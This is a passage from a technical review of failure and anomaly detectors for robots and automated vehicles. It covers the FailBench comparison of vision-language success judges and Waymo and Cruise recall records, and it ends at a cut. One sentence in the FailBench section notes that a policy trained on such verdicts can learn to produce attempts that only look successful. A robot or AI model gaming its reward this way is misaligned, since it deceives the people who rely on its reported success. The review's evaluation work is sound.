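- **Uncertainty about the action.** The policy generates many possible movements for the same observation, and FIPER sorts the resulting gripper positions into bins and calculates their entropy. If half of the movements pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, they are far apart but fill only two bins, so the entropy is just one bit. If they scatter over 16 bins equally, it is four bits.

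FIPER adds up each score over a short period and raises an alarm only if both sums are too high. A new object therefore doesn't trigger an alarm if the policy responds to it decisively.

The real-robot tests had two tasks, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair under a table. Each task had 10 successful runs for calibration and 20 test runs in which the rope or chair started differently. The researchers made the conditions harder, but the failures were the policy's own mistakes. The table compares FIPER with Römer and colleagues' reimplementation of FAIL-Detect's main score.

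| Task | Detector | Failures caught | Successes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rope | FAIL-Detect's score | 54% | 24% |
| Rope | FIPER | 100% | 30% |
| Chair | FAIL-Detect's score | 100% | 17% |
| Chair | FIPER | 100% | 7% |

These results on unscripted failures are encouraging, but they are based on very few runs. Ten of the rope attempts failed, and catching all ten is compatible with a true recall of 69%. For each method, Römer and colleagues also chose the threshold type and scoring period length that worked best across the test tasks, so the figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

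FIPER's best results came from a threshold without a conformal guarantee. Over all five tasks, three of them simulated, this version caught 91% of failures but flagged 35% of successes. A conformal threshold that varied over time caught 72% and flagged 16%, and a constant one caught 59% and flagged 13%. Both conformal versions exceeded the target false alarm rates, which were between 1% and 10%. Römer and colleagues explain that the guarantee holds only for familiar conditions, while many test runs used altered ones. On the two real tasks, the ten calibration runs were also too few to guarantee any rate below 1/11, or 9.1%.

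SAFE learns from the policy's natural failures as well as from normal operation, so it is not a normal-only detector. For the real-robot test, the researchers collected 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or unfolding a cloth. They trained the detector on ten tasks and withheld the other three.

On new runs of familiar tasks, a failed run had a higher score than a successful one 87% of the time. On the withheld tasks, this fell to 64%, where 50% is chance. FAIL-Detect's score, which the researchers adapted to also use failures, reached 64% and 52% respectively, and a simple comparison with the nearest stored examples reached 80% and 60%. Natural failures helped a great deal on the tasks they came from but much less on new ones, even with the same robot and policy. *SAFE* suggests that the failures in these 13 tasks were too diverse to share a recognisable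 pattern inside the policy.

SAFE also uses conformal thresholds, and its false alarm rate exceeded the target in three of the five sets of tests. The researchers had calibrated it on familiar tasks and tested it on unfamiliar ones, so the calibration and test runs were not exchangeable.

### New lighting, clutter and wording

Less drastic changes can also break the assumption behind the threshold. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, tested SAFE on a real robot arm with new objects and tasks, clutter, different lighting and changed starting positions. They then tried to repair SAFE by putting distracting objects in the scene, rewording the instructions and running the policy again. They added the new runs, both successes and failures, to the detector's training data, calibration data or both.

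The table gives F1 scores for two versions of the π0 policy, averaged over nine threshold settings.

| Detector | π0 | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm on every run | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| SAFE | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| SAFE, altered runs in calibration only | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| SAFE, altered runs in training only | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| SAFE, altered runs in both | 0.54 | 0.81 |

The altered runs clearly help, but for π0 every version of the detector had a lower F1 score than a rule that raises an alarm on every run. F1 favours that rule because it ignores correctly recognised successes, and around 60% of the test runs were failures. The rule would be useless in practice because the robot would always stop, but its higher score shows that the repaired detector still missed many failures. The nine settings also include target false alarm rates as high as 90%, far above what anyone would use.

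The full method also beat SAFE for both policies on a separate measure of how well the detectors distinguished failures from successes. Part of the improvement may come simply from having more data, since the altered runs increased the training set for π0 from 44 runs to as many as 76.

Rajaprakash and colleagues also trained the detector entirely on simulated runs and then calibrated it on real ones. This worked better than training and calibrating on their smaller set of real runs. The simulated failures were the policy's own mistakes, not the result of a program disturbing its movements, and the detector took the policy's internal signals as input rather than raw images. Both factors may have made the transfer to real runs easier than it was for detectors trained on scripted failures.

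None of this restores the conformal guarantee. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that the altered runs are not exchangeable with those in deployment, and that performance may still drop when the robot encounters a change they did not include. Their method therefore also depends on a list, but of changes in conditions rather than failures. Such a list is probably easier to write, but it can also be incomplete.

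### Unusual is not the same as dangerous

Many of the anomalies that normal-only detectors flag are as harmless as the green towel, but these false alarms can cause harm by distracting people. In an example from *Hazard or Anomaly?* (2026), a first responder mistakes a red costume for blood and pays less attention to a real hazard nearby.

Santhanam, Mitrevski and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies*, tested a detector on a robot arm reaching for a door handle. The detector compares each camera image with 3,700 images from normal operation and flags it if the closest match is too different. On 467 labelled test images, it caught 82% of the anomalies, and 74% of its alarms were correct. That works out to about 28 false alarms in 371 normal images, or 7.5%. At 15 images a second, this would be roughly one false alarm per second, although they probably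 come in bursts. Many of the false alarms came from images blurred by the robot's movement.

The robot could tolerate this because it only had to pause for a few seconds after an alarm, shift slightly, and start again from a different position. In 20 attempts with obstructions and other disturbances, it reached the handle 75% of the time with this system and never without it. In a second task, placing an object in a bowl, it succeeded 60% of the time with the system and 48% without, a difference of three attempts out of 25. These trials, like *Guardian*'s, did not compare the system with random retries.

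Rolland and colleagues labelled anomalies and failures separately to measure the difference between them. Screws left on a workbench were an anomaly, while a dropped soldering iron was a failure. On a soldering task, they first scored their detector on how well it found anomalies of any kind. When they instead counted harmless anomalies as normal, the share of normal observations that the detector correctly classified as normal fell by 23%.

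Their remedy is a semantic filter. When the detector raises an alarm, a VLM assesses whether the anomaly threatens the task, using a description of the task, the current image, the matching image from a successful demonstration and a map of the suspicious area. With the filter, the system caught 85.8% of failures and wrongly flagged 25.2% of normal observations, a better balance than the detector achieved alone.

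The filter can only cancel alarms, so it can't recover a failure that the detector missed, and it sometimes cancels a correct alarm. If it cancelled one in ten correct alarms, a detector's recall would drop from 0.95 to about 0.86. The filter also takes time and computing power each time it runs, and it runs constantly if the detector raises many false alarms.

For vehicles, *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (2026) evaluates the car's response instead of the scene. A VLM infers what the car should do from video that ends before the outcome, and the monitor compares this with the car's actual movement. A stop sign printed on a billboard therefore counts as an anomaly only if the car brakes. Because the monitor needs the car's response first, it can detect mistakes but not anticipate them.

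### Failures that look normal

Filters reduce false alarms, but some failures don't look unusual. Santhanam and colleagues' detector missed a collision between the gripper and the door handle, and they suggest adding force or sound sensors to catch such events. Rolland and colleagues describe a robot that has to press buttons in a particular order. If it presses them in the wrong order, each image may still match one from a successful demonstration.

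Hazards can also be part of the normal data. Suppose the kindergarten robot learned from people who often put cans down two centimetres from the edge of the table. A detector trained only on this data would accept these placements, and might raise an alarm when the robot put a can safely in the middle. Recording more normal runs would reinforce this. To flag cans near the edge, the detector needs information that normal operation does not contain, such as a safety rule or examples labelled as hazardous.

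## A comparison of thirteen detectors on fourteen independent sources

Nearly every detector score so far comes from the people who built the detector, using test data they chose or made themselves. A high score can therefore reflect a good detector or an easy test. To tell which, Navasardyan and colleagues ran thirteen detectors built by others on recordings from fourteen public sources, and published the results in *FailBench* in September 2026.

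### What the benchmark contains

The group screened about 30 collections and kept fourteen, twelve from real robots and two from simulators. Each had to show a robot's attempts at a task through to the end, include its own outcome labels, and add a task, robot or type of failure that the others lacked. The final benchmark has 2,197 attempts, including 1,176 failures. The group inspected about a quarter of the attempts by hand and replaced any whose label looked wrong or ambiguous.

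Navasardyan and colleagues report that 75% of the failures are natural, but their counts for the individual sources add up to 848 of 1,176, or 72%. Of those 848, 300 happened in a simulator, which leaves 548 natural failures on real robots, a little under half of the total. Some of these are mistakes by policies, and others by people operating an arm remotely. Most of the failures that aren't natural were staged or were constructed after the recording.

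Each model receives the instruction and the recording and judges whether the attempt succeeded. Models that accept video get the clip, and the others get 32 evenly spaced frames. Two sources provide only images from the start and end of each attempt. The main score is balanced accuracy, averaged over the sources with equal weight, so chance is 0.50. This average excludes one source, the 30 public real-robot recordings from RoboFail, because it contains no successes.

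### The scores

The comparison includes six general-purpose VLMs, two models trained for robot work but not for detecting failures, and five purpose-built detectors. The last column shows the score on the hardest source, in which a robot arm assembles and takes apart pieces on a standard task board.

| Model | Kind | Average | Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | General-purpose | 0.77 | 0.60 |
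| Gemma-4-31B | General-purpose | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | General-purpose | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o | General-purpose | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | General-purpose | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| *Guardian* | Purpose-built | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| RoboReward-8B | Purpose-built | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 | Robot work | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| ViFailback-8B | Purpose-built | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| HY-Embodied-0.5 | Robot work | 0.54 | 0.50 |
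| Qwen3-VL-2B | General-purpose | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| RoboFAC-7B | Purpose-built | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| I-FailSense | Purpose-built | 0.50 | 0.49 |

The best model is wrong about once in four attempts. Its lead over Gemma is small enough to be due to chance, and Gemma scores higher if all attempts are pooled instead of averaged by source. The purpose-built detectors all score below every general-purpose model except the smallest.

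No model exceeds 0.60 on assembly, and with only 124 attempts, a score of 0.60 has a standard error of about 0.04. In a shot of the whole workspace, a fully inserted peg and one that stops just short can differ by a few dozen pixels. Gemma scores 0.95 on a set of staged tabletop mistakes.

Navasardyan and colleagues conclude that detectors do well when the outcome depends on which object moved, and badly when it depends on physical contact. They inspected only a small share of the errors, did not label the benchmark for contact, and say the inspection has no statistical support. The low assembly scores fit this explanation, but the models' unfamiliarity with the task board may also have lowered them. If contact is the problem, the reel handover is also a hard case.

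A majority vote of the three strongest models scored 0.78, against 0.76 for the best one alone, even though the models often make mistakes on different attempts. On assembly, the vote scored only 0.55.

### Purpose-built detectors and their base models

A purpose-built detector might score badly simply because it started from a weak base model. The group therefore ran the base models too.

| Detector | After fine-tuning | Base model |
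|---|---|---|
| *Guardian* | 0.627 | 0.629 |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.619 | 0.675 |
| ViFailback-8B | 0.587 | 0.675 |
| RoboFAC-7B | 0.514 | 0.555 |
| I-FailSense | 0.503 | 0.506 |

None of the five improved on its base model. *Guardian* and I-FailSense effectively tied with theirs, and the other three scored 4 to 9 points lower. Even on real recordings from its own developers, RoboFAC-7B scored 0.53, below its base model's 0.68.

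*Guardian* scored higher than its base model on the two sources that its developers had made. The score rose from 0.56 to 0.85 on edited BridgeData recordings, similar to ones it had trained on, and from 0.58 to 0.74 on UR5-Fail. On the other eleven sources, it averaged 0.596, while its base model averaged 0.639.

UR5-Fail is debatable as a home source because its recordings come from the developers' own robot but were not part of *Guardian*'s main training set. Counting it as one makes little difference, since removing only the BridgeData source gives 0.608 for *Guardian* and 0.634 for the base model.

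Navasardyan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning made these models worse outside their training data. The data are too weak to support this conclusion for *Guardian*. Across the eleven sources, its difference from the base model ranges from 23 points worse to 20 points better, so the average deficit of 4 points has a standard error of about 3.5. The source with the 23-point loss also has only 13 successes. The data do show that training on manufactured failures brought no visible benefit on other people's recordings.

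Training on synthetic failures may not be the only reason a detector improves on a familiar robot arm but not on unfamiliar ones. The judge that Chen trained partly on real policy failures showed the same pattern.

### How flagging nearly everything can score 81%

RoboFAC-7B has a published accuracy of 80.6% on real recordings but scores 0.53 on recordings from the same collection in *FailBench*. The model behaves the same way in both tests, which differ in their mix of successes and failures.

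*FailBench* took 30 failures and 30 successes from the collection. RoboFAC-7B flagged all 30 failures, but it also flagged 28 of the 30 successes. Its balanced accuracy is therefore

½ × (30/30 + 2/30) = 0.533

The published test set has 960 failures and 244 successes, so 79.7% of it is failures. With the same behaviour, plain accuracy on that set would be

0.797 × 30/30 + 0.203 × 2/30 = 0.811

This is within half a percentage point of the published figure. A program that answered "failure" without looking at the recording would score 79.7%.

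ViFailback's published test set is even less balanced, with 445 failures and 55 successes. Always answering "failure" would score 89%, and the Qwen3-VL-8B base model has a published score of 90%. In *FailBench*, ViFailback-8B and RoboFAC-7B make largely the same errors, because both flag most successes as failures.

### Why *Guardian*'s own paper reports gains

Pacaud and colleagues report that *Guardian* performed best overall on three real test sets it had not trained on, ahead of GPT-4o. In *FailBench*, it is 6 points behind GPT-4o. The two papers report similar scores on the data they share, the execution failures in UR5-Fail. Pacaud and colleagues give both models 0.77, and *FailBench* gives *Guardian* 0.74 and GPT-4o 0.76. The conflict must therefore come from the other data and the tasks the models were given on it.

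Unlike UR5-Fail, *FailBench* has no planning questions. Planning is the only part of UR5-Fail on which *Guardian* beats GPT-4o, by 0.89 to 0.85.

*Guardian*'s accuracy of 0.86 on RoboFail is also less impressive than it first appears, because the execution questions in Pacaud and colleagues' version seem to be mostly successes. RoboFAC-7B, which labels nearly everything a failure, answers only 25% of them correctly. If it correctly identifies one success in fifteen, as it did in *FailBench*, then about 30 of the 153 questions are failures. Always answering "success" would then score about 0.80, which is the same as GPT-4o and about 0.06 below *Guardian*.

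*FailBench* also tested *Guardian* on a different task from the one it was trained for. *Guardian* was trained to check one step at a time from images taken before and after the step, whereas most *FailBench* sources show a whole attempt on video. It flagged only nine of the 30 RoboFail recordings. *Guardian*'s developers made the only two sources that provide start and end images, so the benchmark can't separate the effect of familiar data from the effect of a familiar format. Splitting attempts from the other sources into steps and giving *Guardian* the images before and after each step would separate the two effects.

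Prompts and settings can also shift scores. *Guardian*'s base model scored 0.58 on UR5-Fail in *FailBench*, but 0.71 on the same kind of question in the earlier version of the *Guardian* paper. This 13-point difference for one model is larger than most of the gaps between models in *FailBench*. The lower base score in *FailBench* makes *Guardian*'s gain from fine-tuning look larger.

The best evidence for *Guardian* comes from trials on a real robot arm, reported in the November 2026 revision. Pacaud and colleagues compared *Guardian* with its base model as a verifier. The table shows their total results over three tasks.

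| Verifier | Successes, undisturbed | Successes, disturbed by a person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
| Base model | 28 of 60 | 25 of 60 |
| *Guardian* | 44 of 60 | 38 of 60 |

The gap between *Guardian* and its base model is too large to be due to chance, at least in the undisturbed attempts. Fine-tuning on manufactured failures can therefore help a real robot when the detector gets images in the format it was trained on. But the verifier also checked the robot's plans, and improvement at that task may account for much of the gain.

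The revision, dated 10 November, does not mention *FailBench*. Neither does the project page, where Pacaud and colleagues announce that WACV 2027, a computer vision conference, has accepted the paper. The revision's results for two competing detectors do agree with those in *FailBench*. On execution questions from the three real test sets, the released RoboFAC-7B scored between 0.25 and 0.54, and I-FailSense between 0.43 and 0.53. Pacaud and colleagues attribute the weakness of *I-FailSense* (2025) to its narrow training on mismatched instructions.

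### Simulated and real sources rank detectors alike

*FailBench* offers some evidence that developers could choose a detector in simulation, which would save them a great deal of work. The detectors' rankings on simulated and real sources have a Spearman correlation of 0.95, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Simulated attempts were only about 1.3 points easier than real ones on average.

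This result applies to natural failures, because both simulated sources contain policy attempts that failed on their own. It does not extend to failures scripted by a program, since *Guardian* beat larger general-purpose models on those but lost its lead on natural failures. Similarly, in *FailBench*, *Guardian* ranks first of the thirteen detectors on the edited BridgeData recordings, which are real images, but sixth overall. Testing a detector on the kind of failure it trained on seems to distort the ranking more than using rendered images does.

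A high correlation across models that range from poor to fairly good is also weak evidence of how close competitors compare. On SimplerEnv, one of the simulated sources, Qwen3-VL-8B came first with 0.79, ahead of Gemini 3 Flash with 0.72, but on real recordings it was 8 points behind Gemini.

Navasardyan and colleagues also caution that simulation may hide differences between detectors, because scores varied less there. The published scores support this only weakly. The detectors' averages range from 0.51 to 0.77 in simulation and from 0.50 to 0.76 on real recordings, so detectors differ about as much in both. Most of the extra variation on real recordings seems to come from differences among the eleven real sources, since two simulated sources could hardly vary as much.

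### A tendency to assume success

To understand the errors, the group read reasoning traces from Gemma-4-31B, the strongest model in the panel with visible traces. The traces often mentioned the relevant detail and expressed doubt about it, but Gemma still output "success". One trace about a failed stack ends with "Is there any reason to believe it failed? No." Another leaves unresolved whether a toy is in a drawer or only at its opening.

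Some errors are descriptions of events that did not happen. In one RoboFail recording, the robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl and the bowl stays empty, but Gemma's output describes the apple as clearly visible inside it. In a UR5-Fail recording, the gripper never closes on some grapes. It appears to hold them in one camera view, but the other two views show them on the table. Gemma received all three views, and its output matched the misleading one.

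Not all the detectors share this tendency. *Guardian*, like Gemma, has a higher rate of missed failures than of false alarms, but RoboFAC-7B and ViFailback-8B err in the opposite direction. On the 30 RoboFail failures, Gemma flagged 22, while Gemini 3 Flash flagged only 12.

This is the more dangerous error for a monitor, because the robot carries on after a failure that nobody has noticed. It is also harmful when the verdict is used as a training reward, because a policy can then learn to produce attempts that only look successful.

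Gemma's reasoning traces averaged 1,868 characters when it was wrong and 1,464 when it was right. Navasardyan and colleagues take this as evidence that extra reasoning effort does not reduce the bias. But difficult attempts would produce both longer traces and more errors, even if the extra reasoning helped. Testing whether it helps would require running the same attempts with different limits on reasoning.

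### A small gain from cropping

If the decisive detail covers only a few dozen pixels, removing the rest of the picture might help. The group tested this in two steps:

1. A model sees four frames from the attempt and the instruction, and draws a rectangle around the area that should settle the outcome. It is not told the outcome.
2. The detector judges the attempt as before, but the images from fixed cameras are cropped to the rectangle. Images from moving cameras, such as those on the robot's wrist, stay whole.

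With Gemini 3 Flash in both roles, the average rose from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 wrong verdicts and made 160 correct ones wrong, a difference unlikely to arise by chance.

About half of this net gain comes from SimplerEnv, where cropping corrected 58 wrong verdicts and made 26 correct ones wrong. Without that source, the average gain falls to about 1.7 points, and cropping corrected 165 verdicts and made 134 wrong, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance. Cropping also lowered the score on three sources, and with it Gemini flagged two fewer of the 30 RoboFail failures.

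Gemma's average rose from 0.768 to 0.787 when it was given images cropped by Gemini. Blacking out everything outside the crop rectangle worked almost as well (0.784), while enlarging the cropped area to the original image size worked less well (0.774). The benefit therefore seems to come from removing distractions rather than from enlarging the detail.

On assembly, the best of these variants reached 0.65, above the 0.60 of the main comparison but still far from useful. Gemma's uncropped average was nearly two points higher in the cropping experiments than in the main comparison, perhaps because they used more deterministic settings. If so, a change in settings can matter almost as much as cropping.

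### What the benchmark leaves out

*FailBench* evaluates only finished attempts, so it can't measure whether a detector anticipates a failure or how early it raises an alarm. All its robots are arms with two-fingered grippers working at a table, and 98 attempts use two-armed robots. It includes no humanoids, mobile robots, dexterous hands or road vehicles.

All the detectors use only images, although four of the sources recorded force or sound. Those signals might help most with contact, where the detectors did worst.

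There is no human score, so it is unclear how much better than 0.77 a detector could do from the same recordings. Some recordings may not show the answer. When a person labelled 200 public robot videos for Chen, the outcome was unclear in 65 of them.

### Newer models

The panel lacks the strongest models of late 2026. In October 2026, Chen published scores for several newer models on data from two of *FailBench*'s sources: ArmnetBench, which contains recordings of policies on low-cost arms, and Robometer, which covers several robots and laboratories.

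| Model | ArmnetBench | Robometer |
|---|---|---|
| Best model in *FailBench* | 0.78 (Gemma-4-31B) | 0.83 (Gemini 3 Flash) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.92 | 0.74 |

The newer models look far better on ArmnetBench and slightly worse on Robometer, but neither comparison is fair. Navasardyan and colleagues used only the ArmnetBench attempts by the most successful policy, whereas Chen used attempts by seven policies, and weaker policies may fail more obviously. Chen also gave the newer models only four images from one camera. This disadvantage makes the 0.93 on ArmnetBench more impressive, and we don't know how well the newer models would do on Robometer with full video.

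In tests that Google DeepMind (2026) published in April, its robotics model Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 detected success better than Gemini 3 Flash, the best model in *FailBench*. In July, Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* presented a successor that works on raw video and is meant to catch spills, slips and misalignments as they happen. *FailBench* did not test either of these robotics models.

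Progress is uneven, however. *MotorMind* (September 2026), a study of general-purpose VLMs controlling robots, asked models whether a step was complete. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next was right 65% of the time, and Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0, which is also in the *FailBench* panel, was right 50% of the time.

The best score of 0.77 is therefore probably out of date for general-purpose models. Newer releases do not affect the comparison between purpose-built detectors and their base models, because each pair differs only in its fine-tuning. The contact problem remains open, because neither of Chen's test sets includes the assembly recordings on which every model in *FailBench* did poorly.

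## Incident records of deployed vehicles and robots

Deployed vehicles and robots meet hazards that nobody chose for a test, and regulators publish records of some of the failures. These records show which hazards a system missed, but rarely whether its training was to blame, because companies seldom publish how they trained their detectors. The most detailed records here are three recall reports from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. None of them mentions training data or simulation, so a hazard that a Waymo car missed is not evidence that synthetic data failed.

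Recall reports also omit the hazards that cars handled well and the stops they made for no reason, so the records can't be used to calculate detection or false-alarm rates. The number of recalled vehicles doesn't show how often failures happen either, because a recall covers every vehicle with the affected software. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles in May 2026 after a single event. For robotaxis, the remedy is usually an update or a limit on where they drive.

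The reports describe each error in the company's words, often in enough detail to tell whether the car missed a hazard or detected it and responded badly. Better training data for a detector would mainly help when the car missed the hazard.

### A flood that the car detected

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept the car away but nobody was hurt.

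Training on more pictures of floods, real or synthetic, might not have prevented this, because the car already had the warning. The recall report does not give a cause, but the warning may have been too uncertain. Most wet patches are harmless and stopping on a fast road is dangerous, so a car may need strong evidence before it stops. If so, a detector would have needed to judge the water's depth, rather than just flag water, to help.

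Waymo's interim remedy, applied the same day, used weather limits and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. These measures reduce how often a car encounters flooding but don't improve how it responds. About a month later, Waymo suspended service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and, according to SFist (2026), problems with cars driving into flooded areas. In its letter acknowledging the recall, NHTSA told Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy, which was still in development.

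### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's June recall covered 3,871 vehicles that could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. Another followed in November. The table combines Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) with figures from the November filing, as reported in Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

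| Date in 2026 | Events | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix | Temporary freeway limits and better information about closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area | A freeway pause, then a software update from 16 to 29 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight closed-lane events | |
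| 9 November | Three more closed-lane events | A California freeway ban, a wider freeway pause and a recall of 4,488 vehicles |

The Phoenix cars failed to perceive the hazard because they did not recognise the closure signs. Training on synthetic images of such signs might have helped. But the closures were planned, so the cars could also have learned of them from a schedule. Waymo's changes included better identification of planned construction zones.

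The cause in the Bay Area is less clear. Waymo reported that the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both, but did not specify which applied to each of the seven events. The June update was meant to correct both errors. It also made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone, which limits the harm if a car has already made the wrong choice.

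After the update, in early November, three cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on a freeway. The California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November. It cited "recurring incursions" into active construction zones after earlier corrective measures (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo also restricted freeway driving elsewhere (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo attributed the closed-lane events to unusual circumstances and reported no collisions or injuries. It was still working on a remedy when it announced the recall (Claims Journal, 2026, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*).

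In June, before the autumn events, Phil Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of automated vehicles, argued in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that repeated failures cast doubt on how the company validates quick fixes. Koopman also asked whether a move to end-to-end machine learning, in which a single network turns sensor data into driving, had made errors harder to correct.

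The later events show that the June update did not cover every closure, but not whether it reduced the rate of events. There were 13 events in April and May and 11 in the 40 days to 9 November. Comparing the rates would require the freeway miles driven in each period, and preferably the number of closures that the cars passed correctly.

Twelve of the 13 spring events happened on two days. All the cars run similar software, so a scene that misleads one is likely to mislead the next. An earlier recall also concerned towed vehicles, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. In that case, two Waymo cars had hit the same towed pickup truck within minutes of each other in December 2023.

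A detector's average score doesn't show whether it misses the same closures every time. Suppose one detector misses a random 1% of closures each time a car passes, and another always misses the same 1%. If 100 cars reach a closure that the second detector can't recognise, all 100 may drive in, whereas with the first detector about one would. Testing on a single recording of each site can't distinguish the two detectors, because both would catch about 99% of closures.

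### Alarms that end too soon

In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles because of how they behaved around school buses. The cars detected the buses and slowed or stopped for their flashing red lights, as the law requires, but then set off again while the lights were still flashing or the stop arm was out.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the error to a rule meant to keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. Waymo said the rule had caused no such error until a software release changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car moved off. The cars would have passed a test of whether they could recognise a school bus both before and after the release.

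One of the November 2026 recalls concerned a similar error. A Waymo car was following a police officer's directions at an intersection when something briefly hid the officer from view. The car then stopped responding correctly, and a collision followed. Waymo finished updating its software on 6 November.

In the flood, school bus and police cases, the car's first response was at least partly right, and the usual detector scores would not reflect the mistake that followed. Liu and colleagues' warning-time score, for example, depends on the first alarm in a failed run, so a monitor that flagged a school bus early but withdrew the alarm while children were crossing would score as well as one that kept it active. A test for this error would need labels for when each hazard begins and ends, and should include hazards that remain present after they disappear from view.

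Waymo installed the school bus update in all affected cars by 17 November 2025. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents under review happened after the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Austin school district had documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

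Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). This may reflect an improvement, but citations don't capture every incident. The first known event of this kind, which Waymo found through its own monitoring, led to no citation. The months since March also include the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

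NHTSA is also investigating a collision on 23 January 2026 in which a Waymo car struck and injured a child near a school in Santa Monica. It is too early to say whether the car perceived the child too late, responded badly or could not have avoided the collision.

### The Cruise collision of October 2023

An older case shows how much can depend on what a vehicle does after a failure. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

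Cruise said in its recall report that the car's collision detection system had misclassified the crash as a side impact. The car was programmed to respond by pulling over, which is sensible after many minor collisions but was disastrous here. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed their software so that they would stay still after such a crash.

A scenario list can easily leave out a state like this, because people tend to write scenarios that start with normal operation and end with the failure. Accident anticipation models, for instance, learn from what happens before a crash. The number of possible situations also multiplies after the first failure. If each of 20 kinds of collision can leave a car in ten states, there are 200 situations to consider before the car moves again.

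These states are also hard to simulate. A person under a car is outside the view of most of its sensors, and the impact may have damaged some sensors. *AccidentSim* calculates how vehicles move after they collide. This could help train a car to respond to a crash if the simulator also modelled people caught under or between vehicles.

Incident records can also omit what happens after the first failure. Cruise's first crash reports to NHTSA left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian after the impact, and the company later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. A training scenario built from those reports would have ended at the impact.

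### What operators say about simulating rare events

In February 2026, Waymo presented a world model based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. The company said the model can generate events that are almost impossible to record at scale, such as a tornado or an encounter with an elephant. It also said its software drives billions of miles in virtual worlds.

Apart from the flood, the hazards in the recalls above were much more ordinary: road signs, cones, school buses and a police officer. The difficulty was often how a familiar object affected the car's decision, or how two rules interacted. Generating stranger objects would not test either. To reproduce the school bus error, a simulation would have to run the car's prediction and planning software together long enough for the car to set off again.

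Generated floods are also a problem because the right response depends on depth and current, which an image may not show. World models often show missed grasps as successful, and one trained mostly on uneventful drives might similarly show a car crossing deep water safely. None of the studies discussed here tested whether this happens.

This does not mean that simulation has failed Waymo. The company says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and simulated training may have contributed to that. The recalls don't contradict this claim, because most of the events involved no collision. A car that drives at speed through roadworks without hitting anyone is a hazard that crash statistics don't include.

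### Records for other robots

NHTSA's crash-reporting order covers automated vehicles on public roads, but not robot arms in warehouses or humanoids in factories. For injuries from those machines, US workplace rules require employers to report a death within eight hours, and a hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye within 24. These reports are about the injury, so they may contain little about what the robot detected. Employers do not have to report a robot that drops a load without hurting anyone.

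Surgical robots have a longer public record because they are medical devices. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2016) analysed 10,624 reports to the US Food and Drug Administration from 2000 to 2013. The reports included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 device malfunctions. Failure scenarios could draw on some of these malfunctions, such as instruments that moved unintentionally or dropped broken pieces into the patient. But surgeons controlled these robots directly, so the reports provide little evidence about how well an autonomous robot detects its own mistakes. A report also does not establish that the robot caused the harm.

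Collections based on news reports cover more kinds of machine but depend on what journalists notice. For example, the AI Incident Database's entry on Waymo's construction-zone recall links to stories by Reuters, CNBC and *The Wall Street Journal*. The recall report is more useful for training a detector because it at least distinguishes between missing signs and setting the wrong priorities.

California's new rules for automated vehicles should produce fuller records. Companies will have to report the details of any incident to the state within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if it is serious, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*.

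### From an incident to training data

An incident can become the starting point for synthetic data. For the cars that drove between cones in the Bay Area, the work might go as follows:

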